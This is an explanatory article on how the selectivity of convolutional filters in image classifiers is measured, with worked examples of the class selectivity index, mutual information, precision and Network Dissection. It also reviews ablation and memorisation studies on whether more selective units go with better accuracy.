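# Filter selectivity and accuracy in image classifiers

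## What is a selective filter, and why might it matter for accuracy?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "beagle" or "bedroom". Most of the classifiers in this line of research are convolutional neural networks, which run the picture through successive layers of small pattern-matchers called filters. A single network can have thousands of filters. Many respond to a wide mix of pictures, but a selective filter responds strongly to one class or concept, such as dogs, and hardly at all to anything else.

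Researchers have argued since at least 2018 over whether a network with many selective filters must be accurate, partly because "selectivity goes with accuracy" can mean several things, each of which needs a different experiment.

### From image to class label

A colour image enters the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A filter is a small block of weights, which are numbers that training has set. The network lays this block over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the value beneath it and adds up the products together with a constant. Then it shifts the block along and repeats. The sums form a new grid, the filter's feature map, with large values wherever the patch resembles the filter's pattern. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, replaces every negative value with zero. For a filter that moves one step at a time, the value at position $(i,j)$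 is

$$a(i,j) = \max\Big(0,\; b + \sum_{c,u,v} w_{c,u,v}\, x_c(i+u,\, j+v)\Big)$$

where $x_c$ is the $c$-th input grid, $w$ holds the weights and $b$ is the constant. This value is an activation. A filter together with its whole feature map counts as one unit, so "filter" and "unit" are two names for the same thing. To get one number per unit for a given image, researchers usually average the map over all its positions.

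A layer is a set of filters that work side by side on the same input, and its feature maps are the input grids of the next layer. For example, the network used in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) has 96 filters in its first layer, each with a 55-by-55 map. Four more convolutional layers follow, with 256, 384, 384 and 256 filters. Pooling steps in between summarise each small neighbourhood of a map, which shrinks the last maps to 6 by 6. Two fully connected layers of 4,096 units each come next. Each of these units takes input from everything in the layer before and has a single activation instead of a map. A final layer produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer.

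Later filters depend on larger areas of the image. Zhou and colleagues covered small patches of an image one at a time and recorded how each unit's activation changed. They found that units after the first layer responded to a square about 18 pixels wide, enough for an edge or a patch of colour, and units after the last convolutional layer to one about 72 pixels wide, enough for a lamp or a dog's head. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018) describes the same progression, from edges through textures to object-like patterns, and notes that people can't always name what a unit in the middle layers responds to. Units in the final layer are more or less class-specific by construction, since training pushes each one to be high for its own class, so the disagreement of interest is about the earlier layers.

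Many later networks also use batch normalisation and residual connections. Batch normalisation subtracts the mean of a unit's values over the current batch of training images, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and offset. When the offset is near zero, roughly half of the values come out negative and a ReLU sets them to zero, which affects how selective the unit looks. A residual connection adds a block's input to its output, so the block computes $x + F(x)$ instead of $F(x)$. This makes very deep networks easier to train and lets information bypass any particular filter.

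### Training, accuracy and generalisation

Training starts from random weights. The network classifies a batch of labelled images, a loss function measures how far its scores are from the right labels, and an optimiser adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the loss. These steps repeat many thousands of times. The procedure doesn't assign patterns to filters, so any selective filters that appear in the inner layers are a by-product of reducing the loss.

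Training accuracy is the share of the training images that the network classifies correctly. Test accuracy is the same share for images not used in training, and generalisation means performance on such unseen images. The two accuracies can differ greatly. If someone shuffles the labels at random before training, a large enough network can still reach near-perfect training accuracy by memorising each image's label, but it can do no better than guess on new images. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, contrast such a "memorizing" network with a "structure-finding" one, which relies on regularities that new images share. A claim that selectivity goes with accuracy therefore has to specify which accuracy, and test accuracy is usually the one of interest.

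Much of the evidence consists of rank correlations. Spearman's rank correlation ranks the values of each variable from lowest to highest and measures how well the two rankings agree, from −1 (exactly reversed) through 0 (no relation) to +1 (identical). It therefore detects any consistent rise or fall, even if the points don't lie on a straight line.

### The case for clean detectors

One intuition is that a good classifier should develop filters that each respond to one of the things it has to tell apart. If a filter is active for dogs and silent otherwise, later layers can identify dogs more easily. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) write that the habit of characterising single units by their selectivity comes from neuroscience. Neurophysiologists had long concentrated on single neurons that responded clearly to particular stimuli. According to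 Barrett and colleagues, this was partly because their equipment allowed little else.

In the classic experiment, reported in *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex* (1959), Hubel and Wiesel recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of 24 anaesthetised cats while shining spots and bars of light into the animals' eyes. They studied 45 of several hundred cells thoroughly, for two to nine hours each. One cell responded weakly to a small round spot and not at all to a large spot that covered its whole receptive field. It responded strongly to a narrow vertical slit of light but not to a horizontal one. Hubel and Wiesel attributed this to a vertical strip where light excited the cell, with strips on either side where light inhibited it. A vertical slit fell entirely on the excitatory strip, whereas a horizontal one fell mostly on the inhibitory strips. A convolutional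 filter with positive weights down the middle and negative weights at the sides behaves in much the same way.

In 1972 Horace Barlow developed findings like these into a general doctrine. According to *The unreasonable effectiveness of small neural ensembles in high-dimensional brain* (2018), he held that perception depends on a fairly small number of active neurons in a very large and mostly silent population. He thought that rapid firing in one of those neurons means high certainty that its "trigger feature" is present, which is roughly what people hope a selective filter's activation means. Barlow criticised the more extreme idea of a "grandmother cell", a neuron reserved for one complex and meaningful thing, because it neglects how one perception connects with others. The idea has nevertheless kept coming back. *The Value of Failure in Science* describes single human neurons that responded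 to different pictures of one person and to the person's written name. The press called one of them the "Jennifer Aniston cell", although Quian Quiroga, whose group made such recordings, did not think they were grandmother cells as originally conceived.

Early support in image classifiers came from Zhou and colleagues, who trained a network on 2.4 million photographs to recognise 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries. None of the labels named an object. For each unit, they took the 60 images that activated it most strongly, cut out the regions responsible and showed them to paid online workers. The workers named the common theme, marked the images that did not fit it, and assigned the theme to one of six groups, ranging from simple elements and colours to objects and whole scenes. In every layer, around 60% of the units had a theme that fitted more than three quarters of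 their images.

The last convolutional layer contained many object detectors. Of its 256 units, 15 detected buildings, 9 detected people (at different scales or doing different things) and 6 each detected a particular type of lamp. A network of the same design, trained on the 1,000 object categories of the ImageNet collection, had 15 units that detected dogs. Zhou and colleagues found that the number of units per object correlated at 0.54 with how often the object occurred in a separate set of fully annotated scenes, and at 0.84 with how often it was the most informative object for recognising a type of scene. So detectors appeared mostly for objects that help with the task, which roughly matches the intuition.

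This finding is suggestive, but it doesn't establish a link between selectivity and accuracy. Zhou and colleagues did not remove any units or compare more and less accurate networks trained on the same task. They also counted 115 units in the last convolutional layer that detected no object, and acknowledged that the layer might rely partly on textures or parts. The 60 strongest images show only the extreme end of a unit's behaviour, and a unit that responds most strongly to lamps may respond moderately to many other things. The network's classes were scenes, and a lamp can appear in a bedroom, a hotel room or a living room. A perfect lamp detector would therefore be very selective for a concept but not especially selective for any class. Any measure of selectivity has to choose between concepts and classes. The class selectivity index, the usual choice in this literature, compares a unit's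 average activation for its best class with its average for the rest.

### The case for spread-out information

The opposite intuition is that a network does better when the information about each class is spread across many units, none of which cleanly detects one class. A toy example with three classes, A, B and C, and three units that are either on (1) or off (0) shows how this can work. In a one-unit-per-class code, the classes produce the patterns 100, 010 and 001. In a spread code, they produce 110, 101 and 011, so each unit is on for two of the three classes. Adding the first two units and subtracting the third still identifies A, which scores 2 while B and C score 0. B and C can be identified the same way, by adding the two units that are on for that class and subtracting the other. Both codes allow perfect accuracy, so perfect accuracy does not require selective units.

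Spread codes can also represent more classes. With $n$ on/off units there are $2^n$ possible patterns, whereas a code with one unit per class can represent only $n$ classes. *A specialized face-processing model inspired by the organization of monkey face patches* makes the same argument about brains, where a separate cell for each object would limit the number of objects a brain could tell apart to the number of cells available. The ImageNet network above has 1,000 classes and 256 filters in its last convolutional layer, so at least 744 classes cannot have their own filter there.

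Spreading information across units makes a network more robust only when the information is redundant, meaning that the network has more units than the task strictly needs, with overlapping evidence. If we switch off the first unit in both toy codes and leave the sums as they were, images of A produce a three-way tie in the one-unit-per-class code, while B and C are unaffected. In the spread code, images of A produce a tie between A and C, and images of B produce a tie between B and C. If ties are broken at random, the one-unit-per-class code gets 7 out of 9 images right on average and the spread code 6 out of 9. With redundancy, losing a unit matters less. If $n$ units carry the same weak signal, each with its own independent noise, averaging them cuts the noise by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, and the loss of one unit in a hundred hardly matters. Noise that the units share does not average out.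 A network could in principle have redundant selective units too, such as 15 dog detectors.

Neuroscience has moved some way towards this picture. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) credits equipment that records from many neurons at once with popularising the view that populations are the right thing to study. Barrett and colleagues cite several studies in which neurons with ambiguous preferences carried a good deal of information about the animal's task, especially when analysed together. *Strong and weak principles of neural dimension reduction* (2020) cautions that even when information barely visible in single neurons is plain in the population, this does not prove that the brain depends on coordinated activity, because each neuron might vary with the stimulus in its own way.

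### Four questions in place of one

Leavitt and Morcos show how vague general claims about selectivity are by rewriting one in stages. The first version, that feature-selective neurons are the "foundation" of what a network does, is untestable because it is unclear what would count against it. A better version is that selective neurons should exist if selectivity matters. This is testable but weak, since such neurons could exist for other reasons. A still better version is that removing them should lower test accuracy. The strongest version also specifies how much accuracy should fall and on which images, and compares single units with combinations of units as rival explanations.

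The relation between selectivity and accuracy comes apart in a similar way, into four questions whose answers can differ.

Testing whether more accurate networks have more selective units requires taking many trained networks, measuring the average selectivity and test accuracy of each, and correlating the two. Depth, width, the training recipe or the dataset could raise both quantities even if selectivity contributed nothing to accuracy. Comparisons are therefore cleanest when the networks share a design and a training set and differ only in, say, their random starting weights. It also matters whether researchers count selective units or calculate their share of the total, since a wider network will tend to have more of almost any type of unit.

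The standard way to test whether selective units matter more than other units in the same network is ablation, in which a researcher fixes a unit's activation to a constant, usually zero, and measures how far performance falls. Repeating this for every unit gives each one an importance score, which can be correlated with its selectivity. Ablation is easy in an artificial network, whereas neuroscientists can rarely do it to single neurons. Morcos and colleagues point out that fixing a unit to a value it hardly ever takes could disrupt the network drastically. Overall accuracy can also hide a large effect on one class. If a unit serves one of 1,000 equally common classes and removing it wipes out that class altogether, overall accuracy falls by only 0.1 percentage points.

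Ablation results can be hard to interpret. Removing a useful unit may have little effect because other units duplicate it. A large effect is also ambiguous, as it is in animal work. A rat can notice a few extra spikes in one neuron of its somatosensory cortex, but according to *Strong and weak principles of neural dimension reduction*, a few spikes can also redirect the activity of a whole cortical population, so the behaviour need not depend on that neuron alone. A more basic limit, raised by Leavitt and Morcos, is that the network was trained with the unit in place, so removing it afterwards cannot show whether a network that never developed selective units would have done just as well.

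Testing whether selectivity rises with accuracy during training requires saved copies of one network from many points in training, with selectivity in each layer measured alongside training and test accuracy. Two quantities that both rise over time will correlate almost regardless of how they are connected, so the timing is more informative than the correlation. The useful comparisons are whether selectivity changes before accuracy does and whether it keeps changing after test accuracy levels off.

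Only an intervention during training can show whether forcing selectivity up or down changes accuracy. Leavitt and Morcos describe a selectivity regulariser, an extra term in the training loss that acts on the selectivity of the units. The networks being compared differ only in the strength and sign of that term. If accuracy changes, the cause is either selectivity or something else the term altered along with it, and telling these apart takes further controls. If accuracy doesn't change, class information may still have shifted from single units into combinations of them, which a unit-by-unit measure would miss.

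## How is the concentration of a filter's response measured?

Answering all four questions requires a measure of how selective a unit is. Researchers have proposed many, and the same unit can score near the top on one and near the bottom on another. Most work on accuracy uses the class selectivity index (SI), which Morcos and colleagues adapted from indices that neuroscientists use for single neurons.

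### The class selectivity index

The calculation starts with a unit's feature map for one image. Averaging the map over all its positions leaves one number per image, and averaging those numbers over all the test images of a class leaves one number per class. If $\mu_{max}$ is the highest class average and $\mu_{-max}$ is the mean over all the other classes, then

$$SI = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

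The index is 0 for a unit with the same average activation for every class and 1 for a unit that is active for only one class. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, chose the index partly because it is differentiable. This meant they could calculate how a small change in any weight would affect it, and so include it in a training loss.

Suppose there are ten equally common classes, one of which is "beagle". Unit A has an activation of 1 for every beagle and 0 for everything else, so its SI is 1.00. Unit B has an activation of 1.0 for beagles and 0.2 for everything else, so its SI is 0.8/1.2, or 0.67. Unit C has an activation of 1 for five of the classes and 0 for the other five. Its highest class average is 1, and four of the remaining nine classes also average 1, so $\mu_{-max}$ is 4/9 and the SI is 5/13, or 0.38.

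These scores don't measure how useful the units are. Unit B is as informative as unit A, because the next layer can cancel the constant 0.2 with its own constant. Unit C has the lowest score, but it splits the classes in half, which narrows down an image's class more than A or B does. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge this limit and note that a unit with a little information about every class would have a low SI.

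To score a whole network, Leavitt and Morcos average the SI over the units in each layer and then over the layers, because deeper layers usually have more units and would otherwise dominate the score. They exclude the final, class-specific layer.

### Information, precision and sparseness

Mutual information measures how much a unit's activation reduces uncertainty about the class. For an activation $a$ and a class label $y$, it is

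$$I(a;y) = \sum_{a,y} p(a,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(a,y)}{p(a)\,p(y)}$$

With ten equally likely classes, the initial uncertainty is $\log_2 10$, or 3.32 bits. Unit A's response identifies the class of one image in ten and leaves nine candidates, or 3.17 bits of uncertainty, for the rest. The average remaining uncertainty is therefore 2.85 bits, so the unit carries 0.47 bits of information about the class. Unit B also carries 0.47 bits. Unit C always leaves five candidates, so it carries 1 bit, more than twice as much as the "perfect" detector.

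Mutual information is harder to calculate than the SI because real units' activations vary continuously. A researcher has to sort the activations into bins or fit a distribution to them, and narrow bins with few images make a unit look more informative than it is. The two measures can also move in opposite directions. Morcos and colleagues found that networks with batch normalisation had lower SI but higher mutual information than networks without it.

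Precision depends only on the $N$ images that activate the unit most strongly. It is the fraction of those images that belong to the most common class among them. If 74 of the top 200 images are cats and no other class has as many, the precision is 0.37. Zhou and colleagues identified object detectors in a similar way, but their workers named a theme instead of using class labels. Zhou and colleagues set $N$ to 60, while Leavitt and Morcos set it to the number of test images per class, which was 1,000 for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in 10 classes) and 50 for Tiny ImageNet (a cut-down ImageNet with 200 classes).

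Lifetime sparseness, another measure from neuroscience, describes how unevenly a unit responds over a set of $n$ stimuli. If $r_i$ is the response to stimulus $i$, the usual form is

$$S = \frac{1 - \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i r_i\right)^2 \Big/ \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i r_i^2\right)}{1 - \frac{1}{n}}$$

Sparseness is 0 when all the responses are equal and 1 when only one stimulus gets a response. If it is calculated over single images, it doesn't use class labels, so a unit that responds to only ten unrelated pictures is very sparse without being selective for any class. If the responses are first averaged within each class, sparseness becomes a kind of class selectivity. Entropy over classes is a similar measure. Dividing each class average by the sum of all of them gives shares $p_c$, and the entropy is $-\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$, which is low when a few classes account for most of the activation.

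The table gives all five measures for the three units and for a fourth, unit D, whose activation is 1 for five of the 1,000 classes and 0 for the rest. Precision here uses as many top images as there are images per class, with ties broken at random. Sparseness and entropy use the class averages.

| Unit | SI | Mutual information (bits) | Precision | Lifetime sparseness | Entropy over classes (bits) |
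|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 1 for one class of 10, 0 for the rest | 1.00 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| B: 1.0 for one class of 10, 0.2 for the rest | 0.67 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 2.98 |
| C: 1 for five classes of 10, 0 for the rest | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.2–0.3 | 0.56 | 2.32 |
| D: 1 for five classes of 1,000, 0 for the rest | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.2–0.3 | 1.00 | 2.32 |

Even in this noiseless example, the measures rank the units differently. Unit B is more selective than unit C by the SI and precision, but less selective by sparseness and entropy. A unit scores as more selective on the SI and precision when a single class stands out, but as less selective on sparseness and entropy when it responds weakly to all the other classes.

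### Why the number of classes matters

Units C and D do the same thing, in that each responds equally to five classes, but their SIs are 0.38 and 0.99. For a unit that responds equally to $k$ of $C$ classes and not at all to the others, the formula reduces to

$$SI = \frac{C - k}{C + k - 2}$$

With 1,000 classes, the four other classes that activate unit D hardly affect the average over the other 999. A unit would have to respond to 445 of the 1,000 classes for its SI to fall to unit C's 0.38. ImageNet splits dogs into more than 100 breeds, and a unit that responded equally to 100 of them and to nothing else would still have an SI of 0.82, although its response wouldn't distinguish a beagle from a poodle.

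Chance also inflates the index, because $\mu_{max}$ is the largest of many noisy averages and so tends to be high. If a unit's activations were unrelated to class and had a standard deviation equal to their mean, its SI would be about 0.03 on a test set the size of CIFAR-10's (10 classes with 1,000 images each) and roughly 0.17 on one the size of Tiny ImageNet's (200 classes with 50 images each).

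SIs from datasets with different numbers of classes aren't comparable. Leavitt and Morcos report a mean of 0.22 for ResNet20, a 20-layer residual network, trained on CIFAR-10. The last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier from 2012, has a mean of 0.49. The gap may reflect the architectures or the layers, but it could also come largely from the hundredfold difference in the number of classes. Comparing networks trained and tested on the same images avoids this problem.

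### Silent units, averaged maps and negative values

A dead unit has zero activation for every image, so its SI is 0/0. Leavitt and Morcos add $10^{-7}$ to the denominator, which makes the result 0. This gives a dead unit the same score as an active unit that responds equally to all classes. If half the units in a network are dead and the rest score 0.6, the mean SI is 0.3. Leavitt and Morcos therefore repeated some of their analyses without the dead units.

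Nearly dead units cause the opposite problem. If a unit responds to ten cat pictures and nothing else, its average response is zero for every class except cats, so its SI is 1. Its precision on CIFAR-10 would be only about 0.11, because its top 1,000 images would be those ten cats and 990 images tied at zero. A network's average SI could in principle rise because its units stopped responding to almost all images. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by counting how many images activated each unit at all.

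Averaging over the feature map removes the distinction between a strong response in one place and a weak response everywhere. For example, a 6-by-6 map might have a background level of 0.2, with one of its 36 positions rising to 10 when the unit's preferred object is present. The image average is then only 0.47, and if this happens for every image of one class and no others, the SI is 0.40. Using the map's highest value instead would give 0.96. Averaging therefore lowers the scores of units that detect small objects against a noisy background, relative to units that respond to textures or scenery that fill the picture.

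The SI also requires activations that are never negative. If a unit averaged 0.5 for its best class and −0.4 for the others, the formula would give 9, far outside the index's range of 0 to 1. A ReLU prevents this, but some networks use a "leaky" ReLU that lets small negative values through, and a linear combination of units can also be negative. In those cases, Leavitt and Morcos subtract the lowest activation from all the others before calculating the index. This keeps the result in range but makes it depend on a single extreme value. A unit that averages 1 for its best class and 0 for the rest would score 0.33 if its lowest activation anywhere were −1, and 0.14 if it were −3.

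### Colour and class indexes from the strongest images

The SI gives every image equal weight. Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, instead built two indexes from the images that activate a unit most. For each unit, they averaged up to 100 image patches that produced at least 70% of its maximum activation, giving more weight to patches that activated it more strongly. This average, which they call the neuron feature, is sharp when the patches are similar and blurred when they vary.

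Their colour selectivity index describes the colours in that picture. They plotted its pixels in a colour space with one axis for light and dark, found the direction in which they varied most, and measured the angle between that direction and the light–dark axis. The index is this angle in degrees divided by 90, so a greyish picture scores near 0 and one that varies purely in colour scores 1. If a unit's strongest patches have many different colours, those colours average out to grey and the index is low.

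Their class selectivity index is a different quantity from the SI, despite the name. It counts the classes among the top $N$ images:

$$\gamma = \frac{N - M}{N - 1}$$

Here $M$ is the smallest number of classes that accounts for a set share of the unit's activation over those images. Rafegas and colleagues set the share to 100%, so $M$ was the number of classes present. This makes the index coarse. A unit whose top 100 images comprise 61 beagles and one image from each of 39 other classes scores 0.61, the same as a unit whose top images come evenly from 40 classes. The number of classes available also affects this index. With ten classes, $M$ can't exceed 10, so no unit could score below 0.91.

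The colour and class selectivity indexes were both applied to VGG-M, a network with five convolutional layers trained on ImageNet. About 40% of the units in the first layer were colour-selective, as were 30% in the second and around 20% in the deeper layers. Class selectivity, by contrast, increased with depth. It was almost absent in the early layers, with exceptions such as a digital-clock unit in the second layer, and about 5% of the third layer's units were fairly class-selective. In the fifth layer, more than half of the units had a class selectivity above 0.6, which corresponds to fewer than 40 classes among the top 100 images, and 20% had fewer than 20 classes.

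Rafegas and colleagues also tested the network on grey versions of a set of ImageNet images. Its error rate rose from 27.5% to 51.1%. This shows that the network uses colour, but the test doesn't isolate the role of the colour-selective units, because removing colour changes the input to every unit.

It is still common to describe a unit by the images that activate it most. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026), for example, shows the inputs that most activate a unit to illustrate what it responds to. A known weakness of this approach is that it doesn't penalize descriptions that are too broad. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this with six pictures (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a unit that is active only for the pets. The pictures that activate the unit all show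 pets, which are also animals, so "pet" and "animal" both get a perfect score, even though the unit is silent for half of the animals.

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests. They took the correct concept for a unit and either deleted half of its labels at random or added labels where the concept was absent. A reliable measure should give a lower score in both cases. Only five of the 18 measures they tried passed both tests. Scoring the top images alone failed, as did the difference between a unit's mean activation with and without the concept, which is much like the numerator of the SI. That difference hardly changes when half the labels are deleted at random, because the average over the remaining labelled images stays about the same. The general dog unit has a high SI for a single breed because of the same insensitivity.

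Intersection over union (IoU) is one of the measures that passed. It is the number of cases where the concept is present and the unit is active, divided by the number where at least one of these is true. For the pets unit, "pet" scores 1, "dog" 0.67, "animal" 0.5 and "cat" 0.33.

### Network Dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, used IoU to measure selectivity for concepts instead of classes, and later to compare whole architectures. Their method needs images in which people have marked where each concept appears, so they assembled Broden ("broadly and densely labeled") from five existing collections. It covers 584 kinds of object, 468 scenes, 234 object parts, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. Most labels apply to single pixels, and a pixel can have several. For example, a pixel on a black cat's leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black".

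For each unit, Bau and colleagues ran every Broden image through the network and collected the activations at every position of the feature map. They set a threshold $T_k$ that only the top 0.5% of those activations exceeded. The feature map is much smaller than the image, so they enlarged it to the size of the concept labels by bilinear interpolation, which fills in the new points by blending neighbouring values. They then marked every point at or above the threshold. The result is a mask $M_k(x)$ of the places in image $x$ where unit $k$ is strongly active, and they compared it with the mask $L_c(x)$ of the places that people had labelled with concept $c$:

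$$IoU_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

The sums run over the whole dataset, except for images with no labels in the concept's category. A unit counts as a detector for a concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04. If it exceeds 0.04 for several concepts, the unit counts only for the one with the highest IoU. A layer's score is its number of unique detectors, which is the number of different concepts with at least one detector, so fifteen units that detect dogs would add only one to the total.

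The threshold of 0.04 is low. If the unit's mask and the concept covered equal areas, an overlap of less than 8% of each would be enough. But the mask covers only about 0.5% of all positions, so a concept that fills more than an eighth of the labelled area would fall short of 0.04 even if the mask lay entirely inside it. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds changed how many detectors each network had but not how the networks ranked. This supports comparisons between networks, but it doesn't show that "detector" is a good description of any particular unit.

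The method can only find concepts that are in Broden. A unit that responds reliably to something else gets a low score, so the results don't distinguish it from a unit that responds to nothing in particular. It may also get the name of a similar concept. For example, the method labelled one unit a "crosswalk" detector when a person had described it as "horizontal lines". To check the labels, Bau and colleagues showed people the image regions that most activated each unit of an AlexNet trained on scenes. Among units for which people had agreed on a description, raters accepted the automatic label for 71% in the last convolutional layer but only 37% in the first. They accepted labels written by people for 91% and 82%, respectively. Bau and colleagues attribute the poor result in the first layer to Broden's limited stock of simple colours and textures. A count of detectors therefore understates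 how interpretable the early layers are.

### How far the measures disagree

In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) applied several measures to the same units of AlexNet. They ran about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs through the network and kept the activations for the 721,536 it classified correctly. They analysed 233 filters from the last convolutional layer, conv5, and nearly 5,000 units from the two fully connected layers after it, fc6 and fc7. Most of their striking examples are units from the fully connected layers, so they aren't filters.

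Many units looked almost perfectly selective by the SI. In fc7, 1,487 of the 2,239 units had an SI above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. The unit with the highest SI (0.94) had a precision of 0.11. Among the filters, the one with the highest SI (0.75) had a precision of 0.05, and the one with the highest precision (0.77) had an SI of 0.55. Across units, the correlation between SI and precision was 0.38.

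Gale and colleagues attribute much of this to the many units that have zero activation for most images. The average over the other classes is then tiny, so even a modest average for one class produces a high SI. In an invented example with ten classes of 100 images, a unit that responds to a single image has an SI of 1, the same as an ideal detector. In another, a unit that is highly active for every class, but always slightly more active for one, has an SI of 0.06 and a precision of 1.

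A filter can have a high SI for more than one class. When Gale and colleagues recalculated the index for each unit's second-best class, the conv5 mean fell only from 0.49 to 0.46. One fc7 unit scored 0.81 for both maypoles and chainsaws, but orangutans were the most common class among the images that activated it most strongly. In another test, people saw dogs in artificial images made to activate one conv5 filter strongly. The photograph that activated the filter most was of a retriever, but its highest SI was for "monitor".

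Recall with perfect precision measures how well a unit would work as a detector in the ordinary sense. It is the share of a class's images that activate the unit more strongly than any image from another class. A true "grandmother cell" would score 1. The best unit in the study, which favoured monarch butterflies, scored 0.08, despite an SI of 0.90 and a precision of 0.97. Another butterfly unit had an SI of 0.92 and a precision of 0.98, so it would easily pass the test that Zhou and colleagues used. Of the 60 images that activated it most, 59 were monarchs, but 72 of the 1,241 monarch images did not activate it at all.

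Recall with perfect precision is a harsh test because a single high-scoring image from another class can ruin it, though allowing 5% of errors gave similar results. Another measure, informedness, is the share of the class above a threshold minus the share of all other images above it. The best unit reached 0.91 out of 1, but Gale and colleagues object that over 99% of the images above its threshold were not monarchs. With 1,241 monarchs among 721,536 images, an informedness of 0.91 would limit this share to about 98%. The share is high largely because monarchs are so rare. If a unit responded to 95% of monarchs and only 4% of other images, about 96% of the images it responded to would still not be monarchs.

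Gale and colleagues then examined 49 units in three networks that Network Dissection had identified as bus detectors. They used 100,000 ImageNet images, of which 300 were of buses. Nearly all the bus images activated the units, but so did many others, and none of the units had a precision above 0.58. A VGG-16 unit with one of the highest IoU scores, 0.15, was active for 99% of the bus images and 64% of the others, with average activations of 132 and 16. Its precision was 0.45, which is poor for a detector but 150 times the share of bus images in the test set. Some images with other labels may well have contained buses.

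They conclude that the hidden layers of these networks contain no object detectors. They accept that this is partly a matter of terminology, and suggest that a detector should at least have a threshold at which it responds to most images of its class and is right more often than wrong. By that standard, calling the units they examined "object detectors" is an overstatement. But the units still carry a lot of information about particular classes, and later layers can combine many imperfect signals, so a network may depend heavily on these units even if none is a detector.

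The choice of measure can therefore affect conclusions about how selectivity relates to accuracy. Gale and colleagues point out that Zhou and colleagues emphasised object detectors on the basis of precision, while Morcos and colleagues questioned the importance of selective units on the basis of the SI, and that the two measures often pick out different units. Gale and colleagues' own scores use only correctly classified images. This is reasonable within one network but makes networks harder to compare, since a less accurate network would have more of its difficult images excluded. To avoid a more direct dependence on accuracy, Leavitt and Morcos rejected some other selectivity measures that relate a unit's activity to the accuracy of the network's output, because accuracy would then be on both sides of the comparison.

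## Do networks that generalise better have less selective filters?

Bau and colleagues showed, by rotating one layer of a trained network, that a network can reach the same accuracy with different amounts of selectivity, so this question has no mathematical answer.

### The same accuracy with different units

Bau and colleagues used an AlexNet trained to recognise 205 kinds of scene. Its last convolutional layer has 256 units, so the layer's output at each position of the feature map is a point in a 256-dimensional space with one axis per unit. They rotated the axes at random and measured each point along the new ones, which made each new "unit" a weighted mixture of the original units. Network Dissection found 80% fewer unique concept detectors among the mixtures than among the original units. When they applied the rotation gradually, the count fell as the rotation grew.

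The rotation removes no information. If $f(x)$ is the layer's output for image $x$, $g$ is the rest of the network and $Q$ is the rotation, the rotated layer produces $Qf(x)$. Multiplying by the transpose, $Q^\top$, reverses the rotation, so a new later part $g'(r) = g(Q^\top r)$ gives

$$g'(Qf(x)) = g(Q^\top Q f(x)) = g(f(x))$$

Every image gets the same scores as before, so the two networks have the same accuracy on any test set, although one has five times as many unique detectors in that layer.

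Suppose one unit is active only for dogs and another only for cats, so a dog produces (1, 0) and a cat (0, 1). Rotating these activations by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) for a dog and (−0.71, 0.71) for a cat. The second unit now has the same value for both animals, so it is not selective, but the two units together still separate dogs from cats perfectly.

The rotated network is no longer an ordinary ReLU network, because no ReLU layer can output a negative number such as −0.71. Putting a ReLU after the rotation would lose information. An image with a little dog and a lot of cat, (1, 3), rotates to (−1.41, 2.83), and one with only cat, (0, 4), rotates to (−2.83, 2.83). A ReLU would turn both into (0, 2.83). Since the ReLU acts on each unit separately, it makes the units' own axes special, and training may favour some sets of axes over others.

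The 80% drop is evidence that training favours particular axes. If single units were no easier to interpret than random combinations of units, as Szegedy and colleagues suggested in 2013, the rotation would have changed which concepts had detectors but not how many. Bau and colleagues also trained the same AlexNet three more times from different random weights. All three networks reached an accuracy of about 50% and had similar numbers of detectors, which would be surprising if training picked its axes arbitrarily. So accuracy doesn't determine selectivity, but the two could still go together among the networks that training produces.

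### Networks that memorise

The usual evidence on trained networks comes from Morcos and colleagues, who studied generalisation first and then selectivity. They reasoned that a network that memorises its training labels needs a longer description than one that has learned the structure in the data. The memorising network should therefore use more of its capacity, and so more of its single directions (the activations of single units or of linear combinations of units). Disturbing a random direction would then be more likely to impair the network.

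To test this, they trained networks on data with different fractions of shuffled labels. They used a small fully connected network for MNIST (images of handwritten digits), an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10, and a 50-layer residual network for ImageNet. They then set more and more units to zero, in 10 different random orders, and measured accuracy on the training images, since a network trained on fully shuffled labels cannot generalise. In the convolutional networks, they zeroed only feature maps in the last three layers.

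In all three cases, networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy faster than networks trained on true labels, although networks with more wrong labels didn't always lose it faster than those with fewer. In CIFAR-10 networks, fixing each feature map at its average activation reduced accuracy significantly more than fixing it at zero.

Removing units only tests directions along the network's own axes, so Morcos and colleagues also added random noise to every unit at once, in proportion to how much each unit's activation normally varied. The networks trained on shuffled labels were again more sensitive, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. This suggests that the fragility of memorising networks isn't specific to one choice of axes.

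However, these networks had different labels to learn, so the result might apply only to networks that must memorise. Morcos and colleagues then trained 200 networks of the same design on the correct CIFAR-10 labels. The networks differed in their random starting weights, the order of the training images and the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights. The five that generalised best withstood the removal of units better than the five that generalised worst.

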